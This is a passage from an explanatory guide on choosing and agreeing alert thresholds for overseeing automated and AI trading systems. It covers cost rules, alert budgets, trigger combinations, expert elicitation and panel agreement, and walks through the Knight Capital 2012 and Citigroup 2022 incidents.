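*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) warns of a related error in medicine, where doctors use a similar formula to decide when to treat. If the definition of a disease already includes the outcome that treatment should prevent, the formula counts that outcome twice. Suppose 1% of a system's large orders contain a fault, and one fault in ten costs $100,000 while the others cost nothing. The average fault then costs $10,000, and the expected loss per order is $100, whether calculated as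 1% × $10,000 or 0.1% × $100,000. Multiplying the 0.1% chance of a costly fault by the $10,000 average for all faults gives only $10, and the firm would wrongly skip the review.

Uncertainty about p affects which decisions pass the threshold, but not the threshold itself. If p is equally likely to be 0.02% or 0.12%, the average is 0.07%, which justifies an alert. The method in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* also escalates uncertain cases that fall slightly below the threshold. That is sensible if the firm suspects its estimate leaves something out, but if p already averages over the possibilities, escalating these cases counts the same uncertainty twice.

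Probabilities this small are hard to check. If 16,000 decisions each have a true 0.0625% chance of being harmful, the firm would expect 10 harmful ones, but luck alone could easily produce anything from 4 to 17. Arguing over whether the threshold should be 0.06% or 0.08% therefore makes little sense.

### Extreme losses need a hard block

Suppose one decision in a billion would cost the firm $200 million. At r = 0.8, reviewing a decision for this danger saves an expected 16 cents, far less than the $50 the review costs. But a system that makes 50,000 decisions a day makes 12.5 million in a 250-day year, so the firm has about a 1.25% chance each year of a loss that might close it. Reviewing every decision would cost $625 million a year.

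A hard block on order size avoids the problem because checking one more order takes almost no effort. It also doesn't require an estimate of p, and no firm has the records to tell whether p is one in a billion or one in a hundred million. The firm only has to decide the largest order it could plausibly want.

The cost rule is also unsuitable for such losses because it treats one loss of $200 million like ten losses of $20 million. A firm may be able to earn back each of the smaller losses, but the large one could make it fail. When a fault develops too fast for anyone to respond, r is close to zero and the rule recommends hardly any alerts. Alerts are the wrong control for such a fault, so a low r combined with a large L is a good sign that the firm needs a block.

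### The alert budget

The cost rule can justify far more alerts than anyone can investigate. *SherAgent* (2026) found that security analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one serious alert. At 10 minutes each, the 504 daily alerts would take 84 hours. An overseer with four hours a day for reviews can investigate 24 alerts, or 12 if each takes 20 minutes.

The firm should use the overseer's available time on the alerts with the highest expected saving per minute, which are not always the ones most likely to be real. In this invented example, alert A concerns an order that has mostly traded, so the overseer can do little about it.

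| Alert | p | r | L | Minutes | Expected saving | Per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.1 | $50,000 | 10 | $500 | $50 |
| B | 2% | 0.8 | $20,000 | 10 | $320 | $32 |
| C | 1% | 0.5 | $60,000 | 5 | $300 | $60 |
| D | 0.5% | 0.8 | $400,000 | 20 | $1,600 | $80 |

With 25 minutes, an overseer who starts with the most probable faults examines A, B and C and saves an expected $1,120. If the overseer starts with the highest expected saving per minute instead, they examine D and C and save an expected $1,900.

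*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of ranking on 720 answers to questions about financial documents and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong. A reviewer could check 20% of the answers, or 144. Ranking by risk of error alone caught almost the same number of wrong answers as ranking by risk, ease of correction and impact together. But the combined ranking selected about 102 errors that could be corrected with the available evidence, while ranking by risk alone selected about 43.

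The second method also left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because many were hard to correct. It sent none of the answers that overstated the scope of a claim to review. Park and colleagues assigned the scores for impact and ease of correction themselves, and no human reviewers took part, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to a trading desk. Still, a firm that ranks alerts this way should check which serious faults always rank at the bottom and find another control for them.

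They also note that ranking by value per unit of cost is a shortcut that doesn't always find the best selection. With 30 minutes in the example above, the overseer would examine D and C and have 5 minutes left, too few for A or B. Examining D and A would use all 30 minutes and save $2,100.

Ranking alerts requires less of the model than applying a fixed threshold. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) points out that when the number of reviews is fixed, only the order of the scores matters, so the scores don't have to be calibrated. This holds only when alerts are ranked by a single score. If the firm multiplies p by the size of the loss, uneven errors in p can change the order. Suppose one alert has a true probability of 0.1% and a loss of $1 million, and another has a true probability of 1% and a loss of $50,000. If r is the same for both, the first is worth twice as much as the second. But if the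 model estimates the second probability at 3%, the second alert ranks first.

Trading alerts arrive throughout the day, so the overseer can't rank them all before starting, and the firm has to turn the budget into a cut-off in advance. To do this, it can replay recent recorded trading through the alert rules and find the expected saving that about 24 alerts a day exceed. If that figure is $400, it replaces $50 as the cut-off, because each review now displaces another worth about $400. For a decision with L = $10,000 and r = 0.8, the threshold probability rises from 0.625% to 5%.

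An overseer who can handle the average number of alerts in a day may still be overloaded in some hours. Twenty-four alerts in an eight-hour day are three an hour, and an overseer who needs 10 minutes for each can handle six. If alerts were independent, more than six would arrive in about 3% of hours. Market shocks make alerts cluster, so the overseer will be overloaded more often than that, and at worse times. The firm should therefore test the cut-off on its busiest recorded hours. It should also track the share of alerts on which no one reaches a decision, which Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) call the uninvestigated rate in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*.

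Exceeding the budget also lowers r, because overseers give each alert less attention as alerts increase, so 40 hurried reviews may prevent less loss than 24 careful ones. The firm should still log the alerts below the cut-off. The sum of their expected savings, minus the $50 cost of each review, roughly estimates what another overseer would be worth.

### Combining triggers

A false-alarm rate that is acceptable for one trigger may be too high for twenty. If twenty independent triggers each fire falsely in 1% of periods, the chance that at least one does so in a given period is

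1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%.

If a period is an hour, an eight-hour day has an 80% chance of at least one false alarm. For the hourly chance to fall to 1%, each trigger could fire falsely in only about 0.05% of hours, or about once a trading year.

Real triggers are rarely independent. A volatile morning can set off the alerts on losses, order rates and input drift together. The average number of false alarms is the same as it would be with independent triggers, but they come in bunches, so fewer hours contain any and the bad hours contain several.

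Requiring two triggers to fire greatly reduces false alarms. The table uses the same 50,000 decisions and assumes two independent triggers that each catch 80% of harmful decisions and flag 1% of harmless ones.

| Rule | False alarms per day | Harmful decisions caught, of 5 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger only | 500 | 4.0 | 0.8% |
| Alert if either fires | 995 | 4.8 | 0.5% |
| Alert only if both fire | 5 | 3.2 | 39% |

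Much of this improvement depends on the two triggers giving false alarms independently. If both react to volatility, and the second therefore fires on 30% of the first's false alarms, requiring both leaves 150 false alarms a day and a precision of about 2%. The firm should therefore pair triggers that measure different things, such as order size and the age of the data.

Rules that require two signals miss faults that affect only one measurement. A reversed final signal may show up only as disagreement between the model and the desk, and a frozen price feed only in the age of the data. These rules can also delay alerts. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise between acting on every signal, which is costly, and ignoring signals, which makes the detector useless. But waiting can also be expensive in trading. A system that buys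 2,000 shares a minute adds 20,000 shares to its position while the software waits ten minutes for a second signal.

A combined score uses all the signals, including weak ones. If a signal is 80 times as common among harmful decisions as among harmless ones, it multiplies the odds of harm by 80. Starting from a base rate of 0.01%, one such signal raises the probability of harm to 0.8%, and two independent ones raise it to 39%. Three weaker signals, each only 10 times as common among harmful decisions, raise it to 9%, which passes the 5% cut-off from the previous example, although each alone would give only 0.1%. This probability is the p in the cost rule, but it will be too high if several signals measure the same thing.

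Someone also has to choose the weights. Butler and colleagues' system at Amazon combines several risk scores and updates their weights whenever it receives confirmation of whether an order was fraudulent. A trading firm confirms far fewer faults, so it would probably have to start with weights based on judgment and change them slowly.

Combined scores can hide one serious sign among many normal ones. Many hospitals use the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which adds up points for abnormal vital signs. Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues (2025), in *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration*, studied 182 emergency calls at a hospital where one abnormal sign was enough to summon help. Of the 58 patients who then went to intensive care, only 6 scored high enough on NEWS to trigger an emergency call, and 46 were in its low-risk group.

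The comparison is biased toward single signs because every patient in it had already set off a single-sign alert. It therefore can't show which patients NEWS would have caught that single signs missed. Nearly half of the signs that prompted the calls were not part of NEWS, so the score failed partly because it lacked the relevant inputs, not only because it adds up points.

Better inputs and ranges can improve a combined score. In *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)*, Baeyens, Haegdorens and colleagues (2025) adapted NEWS for frail older patients by changing the normal ranges and adding pain. In 511 patients, deterioration followed within 12 hours of about 50% of the new score's alerts, compared with 37% of NEWS alerts at the same number of points.

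Hospitals that use NEWS often escalate care when the total score reaches five or any single sign scores the maximum of three. Trading firms could similarly use a combined score to rank most alerts, while letting a few triggers, such as a frozen feed or a position that disappears without explanation, alert the overseer on their own. False alarms from these triggers have to fit into the same budget of 24.

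### Estimating error rates from few failures

All these calculations need error rates. Replay gives a good estimate of the false alarm rate, because the firm has plenty of ordinary days. If a rule fires 1,200 times over 60 recorded fault-free days, it will produce about 20 false alarms a day in similar markets. The firm should choose the threshold on an earlier period and test it on a later one, since a threshold nearly always looks best on the data used to choose it.

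Misses are much harder to estimate. Suppose the rule would have caught all five of the firm's real failures. A rule that catches only 55% of failures would still catch all five about one time in 20, so the firm can't rule out a miss rate of 45%. With 30 failures and no misses, the upper limit falls to about 10%. As a shortcut, zero events in n independent trials are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 ÷ n. Likewise, a year of 250 trading days without a failure is compatible with a rate of three failures a year.

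Injected faults provide more cases. The firm alters recorded trading by multiplying an order by ten, freezing a price feed, reversing a signal or removing the venue's confirmations, then checks whether the rule fires. With 100 injections of one fault, a detection rate of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points. The firm should report the rate for each fault type separately. A rule that catches 98% of multiplied orders and 40% of frozen feeds averages 69% if the test contains equal numbers of both, but its detection rate in real trading could be very different because one fault may be far more common than the other. Injections also cannot measure how well the rule detects faults that no one has thought of.

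They also distort probabilities if the firm uses them to train a detector. Suppose half of the training cases contain a fault and the detector gives a new decision a 90% chance of being harmful. Elkan shows how to correct this for the true base rate, assuming that harmful and harmless decisions otherwise look the same in training and in use. The odds of 9 to 1 become 9 to 9,999, so the real probability is about 0.09%, slightly above the 0.0625% threshold from the cost rule.

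*SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes a way to test analysts in a security operations center by injecting synthetic attacks, then scoring separately whether the analysts identify the attack and whether they investigate it correctly. A trading firm could run similar drills in a simulated market to estimate r. If overseers stop the fault in 16 of 20 drills, the estimate is 0.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.94. Across that interval, the threshold varies only from about 0.05% to 0.09%, much less than it varies across the plausible range of L. The true r is probably lower than the estimate, though, because people who expect a drill pay more attention.

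Near misses are real faults that another control stopped in time, such as an order ten times the intended size that a hard block rejected. A firm may have 40 of these for every loss, and it can check whether the proposed rule would have fired before the other control acted. Testing on near misses makes detection look better than it is, because a fault has to be noticeable to become a near miss.

The firm can look for unnoticed faults by investigating its largest unexplained losses and by examining a random sample of decisions that raised no alert. The random sample can reveal only common problems. If the firm finds no faults in 300 decisions, the fault rate is probably below 1%. But if it assumed a base rate of 0.01%, it would have to examine about 30,000 decisions to show that unnoticed faults are no more common than that.

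## Agreeing thresholds with traders, risk managers and compliance staff

The cost rule needs figures for the avoidable loss, the chance of preventing it and the cost of an interruption, and probably no one in a firm knows all of them. Traders know how the market normally behaves, so they can tell a runaway position from a large planned order. They also bear the cost of interruptions, because an order on hold can miss its price. Risk managers hold the firm's loss limits and can see all the desks at once, so they may know that three systems are buying the same stock. Compliance staff know which limits come from the law or a venue's rules and can't be negotiated. Engineers know how the system fails, for instance that its record of positions runs several seconds late when a venue is busy.

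ESMA expects the trading, risk management and compliance functions to set and review pre-trade controls together, with support from IT. The controls should be strict enough to satisfy the firm's risk limits and the law, but also suit the market and the business. For hard blocks, which traders can't override alone, all three functions should take part and the firm should document the procedure. ESMA would prefer risk and compliance staff to help set soft blocks too. If a firm leaves these to the desk or to individual traders, it should train them in how to choose the levels and which variables to consider.

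ESMA also expects a documented method that uses quantitative data. The method should consider the type of trading, the instruments and venues, the firm's risk tolerance, and current prices, liquidity and volatility. It should also cover the full range of signals the system could act on. This matters for a trading AI because the signals it has sent so far may be only a small part of that range.

These expectations apply to blocks on orders, and ESMA doesn't explain how the three functions should agree. A firm could reasonably use one procedure for both blocks and alerts.

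### Collecting and judging past cases

Air traffic control offers a detailed model. EUROCONTROL (2017), the European organisation for the safety of air navigation, publishes guidelines for software that warns controllers when two aircraft may come too close. Staff first collect encounters between aircraft from recorded radar tracks. Unwanted alerts are easy to find in any sample of traffic, but serious encounters are rare, so staff may have to search historical recordings for them. They then put each encounter in one of five categories:

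- *Necessary*: the aircraft came too close, or avoided it only by a late manoeuvre.
- *Desirable*: the aircraft kept their distance, but an alert would have usefully drawn attention to a possible conflict.
- *Unnecessary*: the controller didn't need an alert but would have understood why it fired.
- *Undesirable*: an alert would have been a distraction.
- *Void*: the case is unusable, for example because the data are wrong.

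EUROCONTROL suggests asking controllers about borderline cases. Staff then run all the encounters through a copy of the alert software with different settings and compare the results with performance targets.

A trading firm can do the same with past losses, near misses, injected faults and ordinary trading. Each case should show only what the overseer could have known at the time. If people can see that a position later made money, they will probably judge it less alarming than it was.

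In an invented example, traders and a risk controller disagree about an alert on a system that trades several hundred stocks. The alert fires when a position reaches 50% of its limit. The traders want to raise the threshold to 70%, and the risk controller wants to lower it to 40%. The firm collects 60 cases in which a position exceeded 40% of its limit, half of them faults or near misses and half chosen at random. Two traders, the risk controller, a compliance officer and an engineer each privately mark the cases in which they would have wanted an alert.

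The private round comes from structured expert elicitation, a family of methods for turning experts' knowledge into numbers with as little bias as possible. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan (2019) describes one of these methods, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF). Four to eight experts write down their judgments privately, then a facilitator reveals them and leads a discussion of the differences. O'Hagan advises against inviting anyone who will naturally defer to another member, which would rule out pairing a head of desk with a junior trader who reports to them.

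In the Delphi method, the experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. This suits a firm whose staff work in different cities or are reluctant to contradict a manager, but it limits debate. The method also has no established definition of consensus. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) reports that studies asking for single values have defined it as anything from 51% to 80% agreement. A firm should therefore choose its definition before the first round, so that it can't stop whenever it likes the answer.

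### Measuring agreement

People often disagree about alerts even when they have the same instructions. In *Moving Metric Detection and Alerting System at eBay* (2020), people used the same clear definition to mark points in business data that deserved an alert. More than half of the marked points were chosen by no more than half of the people who saw the data.

Experts can disagree too. *Adaptive graph-based algorithms for conditional anomaly detection and semi-supervised learning* (2026) reports an older hospital study in which panels of three judged 222 alerts about unusual treatment, such as a missing laboratory test. Agreement between pairs of judges ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 on Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected measure used earlier to compare an AI with a trading desk. A majority of the panel found 121 of the alerts (about 55%) useful. That share doesn't predict how useful the alerts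 would be on a ward, because the researchers chose more of the strongest anomalies (*Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, 2026). The 60 trading cases have the same limitation, because half are faults or near misses.

In the trading example, one of the traders and the risk controller gave these answers:

| | Controller wants an alert | Controller wants none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
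| Trader wants an alert | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| Trader wants none | 16 | 29 | 45 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 60 |

They agreed on 43 of the 60 cases, or 72%. The trader wanted an alert in 25% of cases and the controller in 50%, so chance alone would produce agreement on 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 50%. Kappa is therefore

(0.717 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.43.

With only 60 cases, this figure has a margin of error of about 0.23. A sample with very few alarming cases would be even less informative. If each person had marked only two of the 60 as alarming, kappa would be 1 if they chose the same two, 0.48 if they had one in common, and slightly below zero if they had none.

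The direction of the disagreements matters as much as kappa. In 16 of the 17 disputed cases, the controller wanted an alert and the trader didn't. They mostly worry about the same cases, but the controller has a lower threshold for an alert. Because the controller marked twice as many cases as the trader, kappa could not have exceeded 0.50 even if the controller had also marked every case the trader did.

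If the 17 disputes had instead split eight one way and nine the other, kappa would be 0.40, almost the same. But the trader and the controller would be worried about different things, and no single threshold could satisfy both. The firm should calculate kappa for every pair on the panel and count the disputes in each direction.

### Discussing the disputed cases

Disputes often reveal that the alert measures the wrong thing. When the eBay team asked analysts about the disagreements, some said they wanted an alert only after a figure had been outside its normal range for three consecutive days, because the service often recovered automatically. The team added that rule.

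The trading panel's 17 disputed cases have four explanations:

| Cases | What had happened | What the panel decides |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | The position was one half of a hedged pair | No alert if the hedge is in place |
| 4 | An approved parent order explained the growth | No alert |
| 3 | The position grew quickly and nobody had planned it | Alert, as the controller wanted |
| 1 | The position was equal to four days' trading in a small stock | Alert, as the trader wanted |

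Thirteen of the disputes were about what to measure, so moving the threshold would not have settled them. The engineer points out that the system records a pair as hedged when it sends the second order, even if that order never trades. The panel decides to count a pair as hedged only after the venue confirms that the second order has traded. The compliance officer asks the firm to log every alert that an approved parent order suppresses, because a trader could otherwise avoid alerts by approving very large parent orders.

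The panel now agrees that 18 of the 60 cases deserved an alert. These are the 14 on which the trader and the controller had agreed, plus 4 of the disputed ones. The panel classes 6 of the 18 as necessary and 12 as desirable, using EUROCONTROL's categories.

The facilitator has to make sure that quieter members speak and that nobody prevails just by repeating a point. O'Hagan warns that an argument is no stronger because two people make it, which matters when a panel has two traders. If differences remain, the group using SHELF considers what a rational impartial observer would conclude after seeing the evidence and hearing the discussion. The European food safety assessment *Cumulative dietary risk characterisation of pesticides* stresses that this conclusion is not an average or a compromise. Setting the threshold at 55%, halfway between 40% and 70%, would end the disagreement without showing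 that 55% is a good threshold.

### How many false alarms per real one

The panel must also decide how many false alarms it will accept. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* recommends several measures of this burden, including the number needed to evaluate, which is how many alerts someone must examine to find a real one. If there are six false alarms for each real alert, the number needed to evaluate is seven and the precision is 14%.

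Some medical researchers fix the acceptable burden before they choose a threshold. *From Sentiment to Signal* proposes agreeing on an alert budget with the clinical team before training the model. In its example, software scores each patient in a 20-bed intensive care unit six times a day, for a total of 120 scores. If the staff will accept two alerts a day, no more than 1.7% of scores can raise an alert. The staff also want at least one in three alerts to be useful. For a lung disease that flares up once or twice a year, *Short-term prediction of COPD exacerbations based on wearable vital sign monitoring* allowed about six alerts per patient per year, based on earlier research into what health professionals accept.

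*Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes a hospital whose first alert system, without such a limit, produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged. For its replacement, researchers aimed to detect 80% of cases with a false positive rate of about 7.2%. To avoid alert fatigue, they chose a cut-off that kept false positives below that rate but detected only 76% of cases.

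*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) simulated a drift monitor at 27 settings, with 30 runs for each. In trading, the monitor detected the drift in all 810 runs, so the choice of setting depends on detection delay and false alarms rather than detection rate. A simulation can measure both, but not how many false alarms a particular desk will tolerate.

In the position example, the five panel members first state privately how many false alarms they would accept for each real alert. The two traders say 2 and 4, the engineer 6, the compliance officer 8 and the risk controller 15. After discussion, they settle on 6. The firm then replays the latest 60 trading days with the new measure of position. One trader and the risk controller use the panel's rules to decide which alerts were real.

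| Threshold (share of limit) | Real alerts | False alarms | False per real | Extra false alarms per extra real alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 20 | 2.0 | – |
| 70% | 18 | 54 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 60% | 30 | 120 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 36 | 204 | 5.7 | 14 |
| 40% | 40 | 440 | 11 | 59 |

The panel should apply its limit of 6 false alarms per real alert to the extra alerts that come from lowering the threshold, which leads to a threshold of 60%. Lowering it from 60% to 50% finds only 6 more real alerts and adds 84 false alarms, or 14 for each extra real alert. A 50% threshold meets the limit on average only because the average includes the real alerts that a 60% threshold would find anyway.

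Systems with many settings need a more elaborate search. In *Assessment & optimisation of STCA performance*, Reckhouse, Everson and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to find the best trade-offs between wanted and nuisance alerts in air traffic control. The algorithm repeatedly varies the settings and keeps the best results. Among these trade-offs, getting more wanted alerts always means accepting more nuisance alerts, so someone still has to choose one.

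### Checking for misses and running the rule silently

The panel chose 60% by counting false alarms, so it must also check what that threshold misses. EUROCONTROL's suggested minimum is to alert on 95% of necessary cases and 80% of desirable ones, with no more than 75% of alerts unwanted. In the panel's original cases, the 60% threshold catches all 6 necessary cases but only 9 of the 12 desirable ones (75%), which is below the suggested 80%. Six necessary cases are also too few to rule out a high miss rate.

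Two of the three missed positions were growing so fast that they would have reached their limits within 15 minutes. The panel adds an alert for positions growing that fast, which raises 30 more alerts in the 60-day replay, 6 of them real. The third was the position in the small stock, and the panel lowers the position limit for such stocks instead of lowering the alert threshold for all stocks. In the replay, the two alerts together fire three times a day, and 80% of these alerts are false. That is slightly worse than EUROCONTROL's minimum standard, but air traffic targets are only a rough guide for a trading desk.

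Next, the firm runs the new rule on live trading for 20 days, logging each alert without sending it, while the old alert stays active. The firm expects about 60 alerts but gets 95, too many to attribute to chance. The engineer finds that hedge confirmations arrive a second late in live trading, a delay that the corrected records used in the replay didn't show. The panel makes the rule wait two seconds before firing, which is still within the five-second legal limit. Over the next 20 days, the rule fires 64 times.

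### Anchors, recent crises and pay

This procedure relies on people's judgment, which is open to biases such as anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number that comes to mind. O'Hagan asked course participants how likely it was that more than 2 million Muslims lived in England and Wales, and how likely that more than 8 million did. About 90 people answered the questions in each order. Those who saw the 8 million question first on average gave higher probabilities to both.

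The trading firm's current threshold of 50% could have the same effect. The cards should leave it out and show each position in euros and days of normal trading volume, not as a percentage of its limit. When the facilitator asks how many false alarms are acceptable, each person should first write down the lowest and highest reasonable numbers, then a middle value. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), SHELF uses this order to reduce anchoring and overconfidence.

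People also overestimate the risk of events they can easily recall. If a frozen price feed cost the firm money last month, the panel may want alerts on every brief delay and forget about duplicate orders. SHELF addresses this with an evidence dossier that everyone reads beforehand and refers to during the discussion. A firm can compile one from several years of logs, showing the frequency and cost of each type of fault. *Response (minimum clinically relevant change) in ASD symptoms after an intervention* used a dossier when clinicians set a cut-off for meaningful improvement on an autism scale. The clinicians also scored two test cases so the researchers could check whether they all understood the scale the same way. A trading panel could also practise on two cases.

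A harder problem is that panel members may have a stake in the answer. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) calls this motivational bias. Traders whose bonuses depend on profits may want loose limits. Risk managers may want tight ones if they take the blame for losses but get no share of the profits. SHELF records conflicts of interest at the start, and its question about an impartial observer is meant to reduce their effect. The firm should also require final approval from someone outside the trading desk.

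Another safeguard is to ask for estimates that can be checked against the logs. A method developed by Roger Cooke gives more weight to experts who do well on questions whose answers the organisers already know. The facilitator could ask how many alerts a 60% threshold would have raised last month. If a trader says 200 and replaying the logs gives 50, the trader is overstating the burden. Correcting the estimate in front of the group is probably enough, without formal weighting.

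It is unclear how well these remedies work. O'Hagan says that nobody can tell which of the main elicitation methods is most accurate, because a proper comparison would need many genuine experts. The procedure also takes a lot of staff time. At two minutes a case, five people need ten hours in total to judge 60 cases, before any discussion. A firm should probably use the full version only for thresholds that produce many alerts or guard against large losses.

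### Ownership and review

Once the panel agrees on a threshold, somebody has to be responsible for it. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten firms it examined, but some had not clearly defined or documented who owned them. Some compliance staff understood the controls poorly, which made them less able to challenge the traders, while others had strong technical knowledge and did challenge them. The FCA doesn't say how many firms had each problem. Its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, discloses that the regulator used attestations with two firms to make sure they made progress.

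The review also found that, in some cases, a few employees handled a large volume of alerts on possible market abuse. Firms without formal procedures often took longer to investigate and close these alerts. Although the alerts concern misconduct rather than faults in a trading system, the findings are a good reason to decide who will review a system's alerts before approving a threshold.

In the example, the firm's record should contain the exact rule, the replay results, the name of the responsible risk controller and a review date six months away. It should also note that one trader still prefers 70%. If the panel can't agree at all, the senior risk manager could decide, within the alert budget, and set an earlier review. ESMA expects firms to keep statistics on how often each pre-trade control fires and to test controls again after a risk event that casts doubt on them or a major change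 in the market. It also lists changes to thresholds and alert triggers among those after which a firm should consider retesting the algorithm. (How to change a threshold later is part of the section on reducing alerts.)

*When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), a post on the CFA Institute's blog, proposes that investment committees regularly review how often an AI agent operates near its limits, where people have overridden it or escalated a decision, and how its behavior changes with the market. The post, which gives its author's opinion, not the Institute's, warns that firms widen limits to reduce overrides and never tighten them again. Its example is the hedge fund manager Two Sigma, which paid $90 million to settle SEC charges after a researcher changed live trading models for nearly four years without adequate oversight. That case supports stricter control of changes to models,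 but it isn't evidence that firms gradually loosen their limits.

Reviewing how often a system nears its limits is still a good idea, because the number of alerts can be misleading. If the firm later raises the alert threshold from 60% to 85% of the position limit, alerts will fall, which looks like an improvement even if the system's time above 80% of the limit has risen from 2% to 9%. Raising the limit itself will reduce that time as well, so the committee should also see the largest positions in euros.

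## How an alert reaches the overseer and what happens next

Agreeing on a threshold achieves little if the alert goes to someone who doesn't read it or can't act on it. Regulators have published detailed accounts of two such failures, at Knight Capital in 2012 and at Citigroup in 2022. Knight's trouble began with a software installation and Citigroup's with a typing error, and neither involved a trading AI. But in both cases an automated system sent orders faster than people could follow, and the firm's own software produced warnings early enough for someone to prevent or limit the damage.

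### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight began installing new code in late July 2012 on the eight servers that split its parent orders into child orders. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on. In 2005 Knight had moved the part of Power Peg that counted completed trades, so the function would no longer stop after filling a parent order.

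On 1 August, the day the new code went into use, events unfolded in this order:

1. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent emails to a group of staff about an error it described as "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted.
2. When the market opened, the eighth server began sending child orders without stopping. Senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that held trades the firm's systems couldn't match to a parent order.
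3. Engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg there too.
4. After about 45 minutes, Knight stopped sending the orders.

By then, 212 customer orders had turned into 4 million trades. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others, and it lost more than $460 million on these positions.

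The faulty function's name appeared in the emails an hour and a half before the first bad trade, and the SEC concludes that Knight could have prevented the whole event by including them in its monitoring. But nothing in them indicated the consequences, and anyone who remembered that Knight had retired Power Peg might even have found "Power Peg disabled" reassuring.

Knight's main risk monitor showed positions after trades had happened, but it wasn't linked to order entry, so it couldn't stop orders. It raised no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so the person watching had to know them by heart. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. The account where the unwanted positions appeared had a limit of $2 million. Those positions grew by an average of almost $150 million a minute, a pace that would have passed the limit in about one second.

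The staff who noticed the positions couldn't quickly tell where they came from, because the account mixed trades from several sources. They also had no procedure for such incidents. The SEC found that Knight's engineers needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Without it, they tried to repair the system while it was still trading.

### Citigroup, 2022

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how the trader typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. This created an order for 58 million units of an index priced at about $7,684, or $444 billion of shares. The trader checked a field that normally showed the order's value, but its data feed was down and the software had used −1 as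 the price. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see.

At 08:56 a pop-up window opened with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Hard blocks produced 65 of the warnings and soft blocks produced the rest, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and the largest investment firms. The notice also records that the warning about the size of the whole basket was at the bottom of the list. Because of the missing data, it showed only a message that the software couldn't find the basket's value.

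The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down. A second window then gave the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". An algorithm began selling at 08:56:40. The FCA's figures show what happened to the basket:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket created by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
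| Rejected by the execution system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares in under 14 minutes by filling small parts of 283 orders. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators together fined it about £61.6 million.

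The hard blocks stopped most of the order, but they allowed up to $2 billion in each stock. A hard block on the total value of the basket would have stopped all of it. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but the firm had never extended it to London.

The staff monitoring the trading didn't catch the error. In the first six seconds, the execution system raised 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million. The team that normally handled them was on scheduled leave and had passed its duties at 08:48 to a desk that mainly looked after clients' orders. That desk didn't escalate any of the alerts. When European prices fell, its staff phoned other trading desks and searched the news for the cause.

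A second monitoring team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket. When nobody replied, it waited four hours before following up.

The trader found the mistake at 09:07 while looking at the desk's risk system. It showed a rapidly growing short position of $800 million, where the trader expected a long position of about $1.1 billion. Cancelling the order took several attempts and lasted until 09:10:30.

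One of the execution system's controls suspended trading in a stock whose price had moved too far since the order arrived. The limit was originally 5%, but in March 2020 the covering desk raised it to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile. Nobody reviewed it in the following two years. On 2 May the control suspended only 8 orders, worth $2.4 billion. Both regulators conclude that a 5% limit would have reduced the sales, and the PRA says the reduction would have been significant, but neither estimates its size.

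Raising the limit may have been reasonable in March 2020, when ordinary price moves could have set off a 5% control all day, but the emergency change should have had an end date. A firm can set the old limit to return automatically after, say, 30 days unless the risk controller renews the change.

The two notices give the same order sizes, number of warnings and amount sold, but the PRA dates Citigroup's restoration of the 5% limit to 5 May and the FCA dates it to 6 May. The FCA's summary describes the filtered alerts as being about large orders, but its detailed findings match the PRA's account that they concerned suspended orders.

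### What the alert should show

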